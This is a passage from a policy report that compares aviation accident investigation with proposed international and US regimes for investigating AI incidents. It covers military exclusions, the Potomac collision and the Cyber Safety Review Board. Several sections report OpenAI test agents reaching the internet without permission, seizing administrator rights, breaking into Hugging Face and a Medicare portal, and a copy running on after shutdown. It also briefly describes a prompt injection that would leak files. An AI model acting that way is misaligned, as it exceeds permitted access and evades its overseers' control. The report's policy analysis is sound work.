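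The United States and China might agree to this, because both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack and neither would have to let in the other's investigators. But they could not be expected to accept a full joint investigation of a leading model, which would let Chinese investigators work through OpenAI's transcripts or American investigators work through DeepSeek's. Chan thinks even an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

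A third country could reduce the problem in some cases, as France did by reading the Ethiopian recorders. A developer's government could let specialists from a country that both sides accepted check a written explanation against the logs, without sending the logs abroad. Few countries, though, would have specialists whom both Washington and Beijing considered skilled enough to find a serious omission and trustworthy enough to see the evidence.

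The rivalry between the United States and China also does not prevent other countries from investigating together. Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU have fewer reasons to fear that sharing evidence with the United States will strengthen an enemy, and most of the known incidents of 2026 involved American developers. An agreement among such countries would leave out many Chinese models, but it would not require Washington and Beijing to trust each other first.

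## Military and state systems in the Potomac collision and in AI

Even close allies do not open all their accidents to each other. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and the first laws and treaties on AI contain similar exclusions. The exclusion seldom causes trouble in aviation, because fighters and airliners are different machines that mostly keep apart. But on the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The inquiry is a good test of how civil investigators can work with a military participant. AI investigators would need to do this often, since developers sell the same models to companies and armed forces.

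### What Article 3 leaves out

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (United Nations, 1948) applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. This status depends on an aircraft's current use rather than its design, so an airliner that an air force charters to carry troops can be a state aircraft on that flight and a civil one the next day. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) treats registration, markings and ownership only as evidence of use. It lists eleven such factors, including who is on board, who controls the flight and whether the flight is secret.

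Governments had already tried to distinguish military from civil aircraft by their design. The peace treaty after the First World War barred Germany from having an air force, so the Allies asked their experts how to recognise a military aircraft. The experts said this was impossible, but the Allies insisted, and in 1922 the experts produced nine rules based on features such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft fit the rules' description of a military one, and governments later abandoned the rules. The chairman of the committee that drafted Article 3 wrote in 1949 that its wording was deliberately vague because earlier attempts at a definition had been less practical.

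Governments can also disagree about whether an aircraft's use makes it a state aircraft. In October 1985 American aircraft forced an EgyptAir flight to land in Sicily because it was carrying people linked to a hijacking. The pilot thought he was flying a civil charter. The United States called it a state aircraft, citing its government purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the flight. Four months later Israel intercepted a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials and made a similar argument, but ICAO's council condemned the interception.

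If an Italian air force transport crashed in Kenya, Annex 13 would not oblige Kenya to investigate or entitle Italy to send an accredited representative. The two countries could still choose to follow it, as Poland and Russia agreed to do in 2010 after a Polish air force aircraft carrying President Lech Kaczyński crashed near Smolensk. Some countries go further in their own laws, treating police and customs aircraft as civil and using a separate procedure only for military accidents.

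The exclusion probably helped governments accept the treaty. ICAO found no official record of why the drafters chose the wording, but delegates signed the convention in December 1944, during the Second World War. Few of them would have promised to admit foreign observers to an inquiry into a lost bomber. Governments did agree to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft.

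### The collision over the Potomac

The helicopter, a UH-60L Black Hawk, was on a training flight to check one of its pilots in the use of night vision goggles, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). That made it a state aircraft. The airliner, a CRJ700 that PSA Airlines was flying from Wichita for American Airlines, was a civil aircraft.

The controller had asked the airliner's crew to switch to another runway to make room for departing traffic. The approach path to that runway ran close to the helicopter's route. The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and the instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and would keep clear by eye. The NTSB thinks he was probably looking at a different aircraft. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's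 pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind".

The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, on a stretch of the route where helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have seen about 178 feet and believed they were within the limit.

The NTSB led the inquiry because US law assigns it every accident involving both military and civil aircraft, "with the participation of appropriate military authorities". If the helicopter had crashed without involving a civil aircraft, the Army would have investigated. Instead, the Army became a party to the NTSB's inquiry, alongside the FAA, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer and several unions.

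Canada also took part, under Annex 13, because the airliner's manufacturer was Canadian. Canada's Transportation Safety Board sent an accredited representative, with advisers from the manufacturer and the Canadian regulator. A foreign government therefore had a place in an inquiry into an accident involving a US Army aircraft, but only because of its connection to the airliner.

### What the Army supplied, and what others withheld

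The NTSB's report relies heavily on Army evidence, including the helicopter's voice and flight recorder, the crew's training records, maintenance records and interviews with pilots from the same brigade. The brigade's commander and a senior Army safety official testified at a three-day public hearing. The NTSB also printed a transcript of what the helicopter's crew said in the cockpit. Little of this was sensitive, because the Army has flown Black Hawks since the 1970s, many other countries fly them, and this crew was on a training flight.

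The best-known dispute over military information concerned ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell asked the Army for an August 2024 memo on flying with the equipment switched off. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, they still had not received the memo at the end of March 2025 and accused the Army of obstructing their committee's inquiry. It is not clear whether the NTSB had the memo.

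The missing memo had little bearing on this collision. The NTSB found that the helicopter's ADS-B Out was switched on but was not broadcasting, because the Army had installed it with the wrong settings. A working signal would not have helped, because the airliner had no equipment to receive it and the controller could already see the helicopter on radar. The Army's policy still mattered for other flights, and the NTSB criticised procedures that kept crews from switching the equipment on in flight even when their mission was not sensitive.

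The NTSB's complaint about missing evidence in its inquiry was against the FAA, a civil agency, which it said had failed "on numerous occasions" to provide information, even after agreeing to do so. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* describes one such request, for detailed data on near-collisions, which the FAA's air traffic division declined, citing concern about duplicated work. An agency that expects criticism has a reason to withhold evidence even if it has no military secrets.

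### What investigators found and what changed

The NTSB listed the FAA's decisions first among the causes. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed the route regularly, and had relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

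The NTSB also examined the Army's safety management. The Army had no programme for analysing flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they exceeded the altitude limits near the airport. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the preceding year.

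The NTSB addressed 13 of its 50 new recommendations to the military, eight to the Army and five to a Pentagon board on aviation policy. One finding concerned a transponder that the armed services use on several types of aircraft, and the NTSB warned that other military aircraft might have the same wrong settings. A civil agency thus published a possible weakness in military equipment, which the armed services could then check for in their own fleets.

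On 11 March 2025, about five weeks into the inquiry, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever the nearby runway was in use. Three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA has also revoked the rule that let military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position.

Congress was slower to decide what to require of the military. Four senators objected that a defence bill would keep military aircraft flying near Washington "under different rules", according to WBHM's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes*. The bill required helicopters on training missions to warn other aircraft of their position, but let a military department waive this if the transportation secretary agreed. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, doubted that the Army knew how to assess the risks of civil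 airspace, Vertical reports. The NTSB can investigate the Army but cannot force it to make changes. *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (July 2026) credits Congress with significant steps but says that many serious safety gaps remain and that Congress has not yet passed a final bill.

### How AI law draws the same line

The EU's AI Act contains an exclusion much like Article 3 of the Chicago Convention. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems where companies or governments supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers public bodies and private contractors alike, whether or not anyone has modified the system. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civil purposes remains covered by the Act. If an army uses a civil product for defence, that use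 falls outside the Act, but the Act still covers other customers' use of the same product.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence". A country also "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions.

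| | Chicago Convention, Article 3 | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Council of Europe treaty, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Excluded | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military | Excluded |
| National security and intelligence | Not mentioned separately | Excluded on the same terms | Each country may exclude it, under conditions |
| Police use | Excluded | Covered, with some special rules | Covered, unless it concerns national security |

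None of these texts tries to define a military AI model or a military aircraft by its technical features. Such a definition would probably fail for AI, as the 1922 rules failed for aircraft. For example, the computing power used to train a model roughly indicates what it can do, but not who is using it.

### A commercial model in a military operation

In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The following month the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic would not confirm the report, which did not establish what Claude had done.

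The wider military use of Claude is much better documented, because Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed it publicly. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. In a court filing in March, an Anthropic executive said the company could not alter or switch off the model during military operations, or see what military users typed into it.

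Suppose a model wrongly summarised intercepted messages in a future operation, and soldiers attacked an occupied house as a result. Several organisations could investigate, but each would lack something it needed.

| Possible investigator | Evidence it could reach | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The armed force that used the model | Its own instructions to the model, the model's answers and the orders that followed | Independence, and knowledge of how the developer trained the model |
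| A parliament or an inspector general | The same records, if the government provides them | Technical knowledge, and often permission to publish |
| The developer | The weights, the training records and its own tests | The instructions and answers |
| The country where it happened | The damage and the witnesses | Any record of what the model did |

Investigators could replay the failure only if the military shared its records with the developer, but the two were opponents in court in March 2026. No foreign government, including the attacked country's, would have a right to see any of the evidence. The Annex 13 model would therefore help investigators of a purely military AI failure no more than it helps investigators of a fighter jet crash.

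### Civil findings about a model that armies also use

Failures of an AI model in civil use are harder to classify when armed forces use the same model. Civil and military users can also share an aircraft type. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is derived from the Boeing 737-800, the type that China Eastern lost in a 2022 crash. American investigators could still help China with that crash, because the airliner does not carry the equipment that makes the P-8 militarily useful.

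An AI model's most useful military abilities may be in the same weights that its civilian customers use. Suppose investigators find a prompt injection that makes a company's AI agent send out confidential files. If an intelligence agency uses the same model, a foreign spy could use the published finding to attack that agency. An inquiry into how an AI agent broke into a company's network could also reveal what the model might do for a military hacking unit. A government might then classify the whole inquiry, even though the military was not involved in the incident.

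The overlap is only partial. The logs of a bank's agent contain none of an army's instructions, so investigators can examine the bank's case without learning about military operations. Some developers also make separate versions of their models for classified work, and Anthropic announced one in June 2025. Foreign intelligence services can already buy access to the public version of a model and look for weaknesses. The most sensitive findings would be about unreleased models, or about models running without their usual safeguards, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

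Software security offers a partial remedy. Researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the company first and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. AI investigators could do the same, and the developer could meanwhile warn its military customers. The public report could then describe the failed safeguard without giving the exact words that defeated it. This approach would work much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

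Governments would also need to keep the exclusion narrow. Otherwise, a government under criticism could cite one military customer to declare every failure of a model a matter of national security, much as the United States and Israel argued that the aircraft they had stopped were state aircraft. Under a workable rule, the exclusion would depend on the particular use that went wrong, as it depends on the particular flight under Article 3. The rule could require a government to claim the exclusion in writing and name the use it covers, but not to describe the operation.

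### An unwritten understanding on human control

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US government-funded broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

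Without a text, the scope of the new understanding is unclear. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target, or by pressing a button to approve a list that a machine had drawn up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that he supported the understanding but warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

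As Bessent described it, the understanding covers how armed forces make decisions and gives neither country a way to check what the other does. To find out whether a human had really decided, an investigator would need the military logs that every exclusion described here protects. The two governments' incident channel does not give access to those logs either.

### Whether a civil-only regime is worth having

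Critics of the exclusion can argue that it removes the cases that matter most. A mistake in a system that selects targets or watches for missiles could kill many people or start a war. Armed forces also have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly and to hide its failures. Even when the rules apply, investigators may be unable to obtain military evidence. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Annex 13 applied because the airliner was a civil aircraft, but Iran's armed forces held the evidence about the missile crew. Iran's final report blamed an operator's error, and Ukraine and Canada, which had lost many citizens, rejected it as inadequate.

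However, aviation's rules have never covered military crashes but have still greatly helped passengers. The incidents that led people to ask for an AI inquiry in 2026 also happened in civil settings. OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and Grok's users were members of the public. A regime that excluded all military and intelligence use would still have covered all three incidents. Armed forces could also benefit from its findings, as the Army could from the NTSB's work on altimeters and transponders.

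The second view is stronger, because the realistic alternative to a civil-only regime is no regime. No government with advanced military AI is likely to promise foreigners access to information about its failures, and no precedent in aviation suggests otherwise. A civil-only regime could not investigate failures of purely military systems. Excluding these systems would not make them more dangerous, but it could give the public the false impression that someone is watching them.

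A civil regime that defined its scope only by how an AI system was being used would leave out too much. The Russian military hackers suspected of sending LAMEHUG to Ukrainian officials were using a commercial company's model for a military purpose, so Ukraine could not call for a joint investigation of an attack on its own civil servants. The Potomac inquiry suggests a better rule, because the NTSB had authority as long as one of the two aircraft was civil, whatever the other was doing. An AI agreement could likewise apply whenever an incident harms a civil system, even if the agent responsible belongs to an army.

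Governments would probably accept such a rule only if they could withhold operational secrets. The army involved would have to confirm that the agent was its own, say which safeguard had failed and report what it had corrected, but it could keep its instructions to the agent secret. That is less than the US Army disclosed to the NTSB, which had authority under American law. The rule would be closer to the duty of "due regard" in Article 3, with an added obligation to explain what went wrong.

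## What happened when the United States copied the aviation model for cyber incidents

In February 2022 the US government set up an accident board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). It studied hacks and software flaws, which leave no wreckage and often have no single location. The people behind them rarely answer investigators' questions. An AI board would face much the same conditions, so the CSRB's record is probably the closest available evidence of how it would perform.

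The board completed three reviews before the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed its members in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed two successors, both of which would also investigate AI.

### Where the board came from

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin proposed a "Major Cyberincident Investigations Board" in 2012, and he and several colleagues later argued for collecting reports of near misses, as aviation does. The government acted only after the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software and used it to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

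President Biden ordered the creation of the CSRB in May 2021. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the NTSB as the board's model and names Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, as an advocate of such panels.

The new board had the NTSB's purpose but few of its powers. The NTSB is an independent agency with about 400 staff and can subpoena witnesses and documents, whereas the CSRB was part of DHS and could only ask for evidence. Its first members were eight government officials and seven outsiders, including employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. All 15 had other jobs. Robert Silvers, a DHS official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins of Google was deputy chair.

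Biden's order told the board to start with SolarWinds, the attack that led to its creation, but the board never reviewed it. DHS, part of the executive branch, assigned it a newer problem instead, the Log4j flaw. ProPublica reported in 2024 that a SolarWinds review would probably have had to examine a weakness in a Microsoft product that the Russian hackers had exploited. Officials said that others had already studied the attack closely.

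### The Log4j review

Log4j is free software that keeps logs for programs written in Java. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it, and a vast number of commercial products contain it. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Apache about a serious flaw. Anyone who could get a program to log a certain line of text could take control of the computer running it. The flaw became public on 9 December, before most users could install a fix.

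For its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (July 2022), the CSRB gathered information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It traced the flaw to a feature that a contributor had added in 2013, and thought that reviewers trained in security might have caught it then. One federal department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours on the problem, or about a year of full-time work for 16 people.

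The board could not establish how often attackers had used the flaw. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but many organisations had not recorded attempts to exploit Log4j, and most had no duty to report them. The lack of known attacks was therefore weak evidence that few had happened.

Chinese rules require companies to tell the government about such flaws within two days, and the press had reported that officials punished Alibaba for telling Apache first. The board worried that this could discourage engineers from warning the people able to fix a flaw. It put questions to the Chinese government, which answered some of them although it had no obligation to. The answers did not settle the question of the punishment, and the board had no way to make the government answer the rest.

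Most of the 19 recommendations were about good practice, such as keeping an inventory of the software an organisation uses and paying for security work on free software. It is hard to tell what they changed, because agencies and companies were already working on some of them and nobody had to reply to the board within a set time. Governments do have to reply within a set time after an air crash. The board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would stay in use for at least a decade. In 2024 the software company Sonatype reported that about 13 per cent of new Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions.

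In 2023, the board followed with a review of Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. It spoke to foreign police forces as well as companies, and urged regulators to stop criminals from taking over people's phone numbers. The US telecoms regulator adopted rules against this a few months later, although it had been working on them before the report appeared.

### The Microsoft review

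In June 2023 security staff at the State Department noticed unusual access to the department's email, which ran on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They could see it only because the department paid Microsoft extra for more detailed logs. Hackers whom the US government links to China had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people around the world, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

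The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it by 2021. Because of another flaw, the key also gave access to business and government accounts.

The CSRB published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024, less than eight months after DHS announced the inquiry. The board obtained information from 20 organisations and experts. Microsoft cooperated fully, according to the board, and its rivals Amazon, Google and Oracle explained how they protected their own keys. Adkins, a Google employee, had a conflict of interest, and another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, served as deputy chair for this review.

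Even with Microsoft's help, the board never learned how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer able to break the encryption, but it had not kept the logs that might have shown the theft. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Two months later it told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

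This was a success for outside investigators, because the public would otherwise have gone on believing an explanation for which Microsoft had no direct evidence. No outside investigator has similarly checked OpenAI's account of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, because METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine it.

The board found serious failures even though it did not know how the key had leaked. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had nothing to warn its staff that an old key was still active. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government. For example, it wanted cloud companies to provide a minimum level of logging by default and Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan for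 reform with deadlines.

Although the board had no legal powers, Microsoft publicly accepted its criticism. The company's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and was acting on the 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. But it had begun some of these reforms before the report appeared, and much of the evidence of progress comes from Microsoft itself.

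Some of the victims were outside the United States, but the order that created the CSRB gave their governments no right to join the review, see Microsoft's evidence or comment on a draft. A country whose citizens died in an air crash can at least send an expert to the inquiry.

### The end of the board

By January 2025 the board had begun investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. On 20 January, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB. He cited the need to avoid misusing resources. The board never reported on Salt Typhoon.

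In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to put the CSRB into law and give it limited subpoena power. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would still have kept the board inside the department, under the secretary. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing that January on the board's results and the questions it had left open. Witnesses raised members' conflicts of interest and the board's lack of full-time investigators, but Congress passed no law to establish the board.

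Congress also attached the NTSB to a department, the new Department of Transportation, when it created the board in 1967. It made the board fully independent in 1974, reasoning that an investigator cannot properly judge government agencies while belonging to one. The CSRB did not last long enough to be made independent in the same way.

### What came from the subject and what came from the design

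Fairly few of the things that went wrong with the CSRB had to do with software, so its end does not prove that the aviation model is unsuited to software.

| Problem | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could question the attacker | The hackers in the Microsoft case | The subject |
| A foreign government answered only in part | China and the Log4j flaw | The subject |
| The company under review held the evidence | Microsoft's records of its keys | The subject, made worse by the lack of subpoenas |
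| The evidence no longer existed | Microsoft's missing logs | No rule on keeping records |
| Nobody had counted the attacks | Log4j | No general duty to report |
| Members worked for companies with a stake in the result | Google and Microsoft employees on the board | Design |
| The executive branch chose the cases | SolarWinds | Design |
| The executive branch could end an inquiry | Salt Typhoon | Design |

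The two problems that came only from the nature of cyber incidents limited what the board could find, but it still produced useful reports. A state-backed hacker is like a saboteur who blows up an airliner and escapes, in that investigators can still ask why the bomb got on board. Investigators are often better placed in the known AI cases, because the developer is a company they can locate. OpenAI had far more information about its agents than Microsoft had about the Chinese hackers.

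The most serious shared problem is that companies hold the evidence. Microsoft cooperated, was severely criticised and suffered publicly as a result. The next company might decide to refuse, and the CSRB could not have forced it to cooperate. Subpoenas would help, but they cannot recover logs that a company never kept.

Having industry members on the CSRB also helped, because people who run large networks know which questions to ask. The NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers too, but they assist its investigators as parties to an inquiry and do not sit on the board or vote on its findings. The CSRB could have used experts from Google and Microsoft in the same way.

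### Two successors in Congress

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. In November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. In July 2024, after a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world, Torres had told the news site MeriTalk that he planned a bill to put the CSRB into law.

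The table's details of Markey's bill come from Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, and the government news site ExecutiveGov. Its details of the ROOT CAUSE Act come from Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

| | CSRB | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
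| Place in government | Inside DHS | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS |
| Members | 15 officials and industry experts, part-time | Five, with Senate confirmation and five-year terms; at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| What it reviews | Significant cyber incidents | Major incidents on federal civilian and other systems, especially critical infrastructure | Major incidents, including attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism |
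| How a review starts | Mainly by decision of DHS or the White House | The board investigates incidents within its remit | By majority vote of the board, using published criteria |
| Subpoenas | No | Yes | None reported |
| Near misses | No | Yes, with voluntary anonymous reports | None reported |
| Foreign investigators | No role | None reported | None reported |

Markey's board would closely resemble the NTSB, which also has five Senate-confirmed members on five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. A homeland security secretary could not abolish the new board with a memo. But a president could still weaken its independence by leaving seats empty or by removing members before their terms end, as President Trump did in May 2025 with the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown.

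The ROOT CAUSE Act addresses only some of the CSRB's weaknesses. The board's members would choose its cases by vote, and the published criteria would make it more awkward to skip a case like SolarWinds. But CISA helps protect federal networks and advises companies on security, so its decisions may have contributed to an incident the board has to judge. Annex 13 separates investigators from aviation regulators for this reason. The bill would set rules on the board's access to information, but without subpoenas the board would depend on voluntary cooperation, as the CSRB did.

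In 2024 Torres called for "an automatic process" of investigation after a cyber event, which neither a vote nor a list of criteria provides. A country where an airliner crashes has to investigate even if its officials don't want to, and that duty is part of what makes the aviation system useful to other countries.

### Which AI cases the bills would cover

Neither bill fits the AI incidents of 2026 exactly. Hugging Face is an American company, and its case looks serious enough for the ROOT CAUSE board to take up. Markey's bill is less certain to cover it. Johnson describes that bill's reviews as covering hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and a website that hosts AI models may be neither. ExecutiveGov describes a wider scope that includes other systems but gives particular attention to critical infrastructure.

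The Medicare portal is a harder case, because the system belonged to the Australian government. Infosecurity Magazine describes the ROOT CAUSE board as examining incidents that affect US organisations, so it might have had no authority to investigate, even though almost all the evidence about the agent was in the United States. Markey's provision on near misses could cover the intrusion if the board treated it as a warning about American systems, but that would be a generous reading. The Grok images would fall outside both bills, since nobody had hacked anything.

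The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, also has gaps. It would make companies report certain incidents to DHS within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that involve systems a company offers to others. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill, began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so it probably would not have counted.

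News reports up to early December mention no vote on Markey's bill or the ROOT CAUSE Act. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. Luttrell announced in 2025 that he would not seek another term. Democrats will control the next House. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government does not enforce existing laws. Because the ROOT CAUSE Act has a sponsor from each party, the idea of a board may survive the change in control.

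To allow joint investigations, either bill would also have to let the board share evidence with foreign governments and admit their investigators. Australia, one possible partner, passed a law in 2024 to create a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can order companies to hand over documents and is not allowed to assign blame. If the United States had had a similar board with permission to cooperate, the two boards could have examined the Medicare case together without a new treaty.

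### Safety findings and legal blame

Both bills follow aviation in separating the investigation of causes from punishment. The current inquiries into OpenAI combine the two. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida acting individually. California has subpoenaed the company, and Florida has asked a court for a temporary injunction.

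Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee can hold hearings and publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and can seek binding orders against a company. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency's inquiry covers several AI developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face. State attorneys general can sue under their own states' laws.

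All of them can get evidence that METR and Redwood could only request. None has the main job of finding out what other developers should change, and a prosecutor or regulator preparing a case will often keep the evidence confidential for years. The FTC has an advantage in international work because a 2006 law lets it share evidence with foreign enforcement agencies.

### The case for keeping blame out

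Companies that expect to be sued have good reason to avoid writing down what went wrong. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers commonly take charge of the investigation after a breach so that its findings will count as confidential legal advice. Some tell the forensic experts not to write a report or recommend improvements, in case a court later orders the company to disclose them.

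The fear is reasonable. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a forensic report on its data breach to customers who were suing the bank. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and, unusually, its head of security, partly over what staff had written to one another. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025, but by then security officers across the country had seen one of their peers sued. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI likewise hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

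An AI investigation may depend even more on frank witnesses. Logs show that OpenAI's staff received an alert, but only the staff can explain what they thought it meant and why they decided not to stop the test. An engineer under subpoena from California will probably answer those questions through a lawyer.

Legal protection would not remove every reason for silence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. They treat the dismissals as telling, though the timing alone does not establish why the company acted. An employee who fears losing her job gains little from a promise that nobody will quote her in court, because a board's no-blame rule does not protect her from her employer.

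### The case against a no-blame inquiry

Nguyen and colleagues make the strongest argument on the other side. They object to describing OpenAI's agents with words such as "rogue" and "misaligned", which suggest that a machine made the important choices. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did help build the company's defence. They would begin with the managers' decisions and treat the incident as an ordinary failure of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible.

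The evidence is a 64-day timeline compiled from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and did not shut it down. After an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken over a system with administrator rights. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the test on 7 July, days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after confirming their part in the intrusion, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

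Investigators can ask who decided to resume the test on 7 July without having a theory of machine behaviour. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures so that it can regulate, which goes further than collecting lessons.

The Tempe crash is also a precedent for management facing few consequences. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The vehicle's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Nobody else was sentenced, although the NTSB had also found fault with Uber's safety culture.

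But the prosecutors chose that outcome, and the NTSB's inquiry did not cause it. The NTSB put Uber's failures on the public record, as the CSRB did with Microsoft's. Both boards examined management closely, although neither could punish it. The danger that Nguyen and colleagues describe comes from asking too narrow a question, and a prosecutor can do that as easily as a safety board. Nguyen and colleagues' own approach is also incomplete. If an inquiry stopped at OpenAI's managers, Anthropic or Google would learn little about whether their own agents would also look for a way out of a test.

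### How much protection to give

The disagreement becomes smaller when the question is exactly what the law should protect. American aviation law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages. Victims' lawyers can still use the factual material that investigators collect and demand the company's own records in the usual way, but they cannot read the board's conclusion to a jury.

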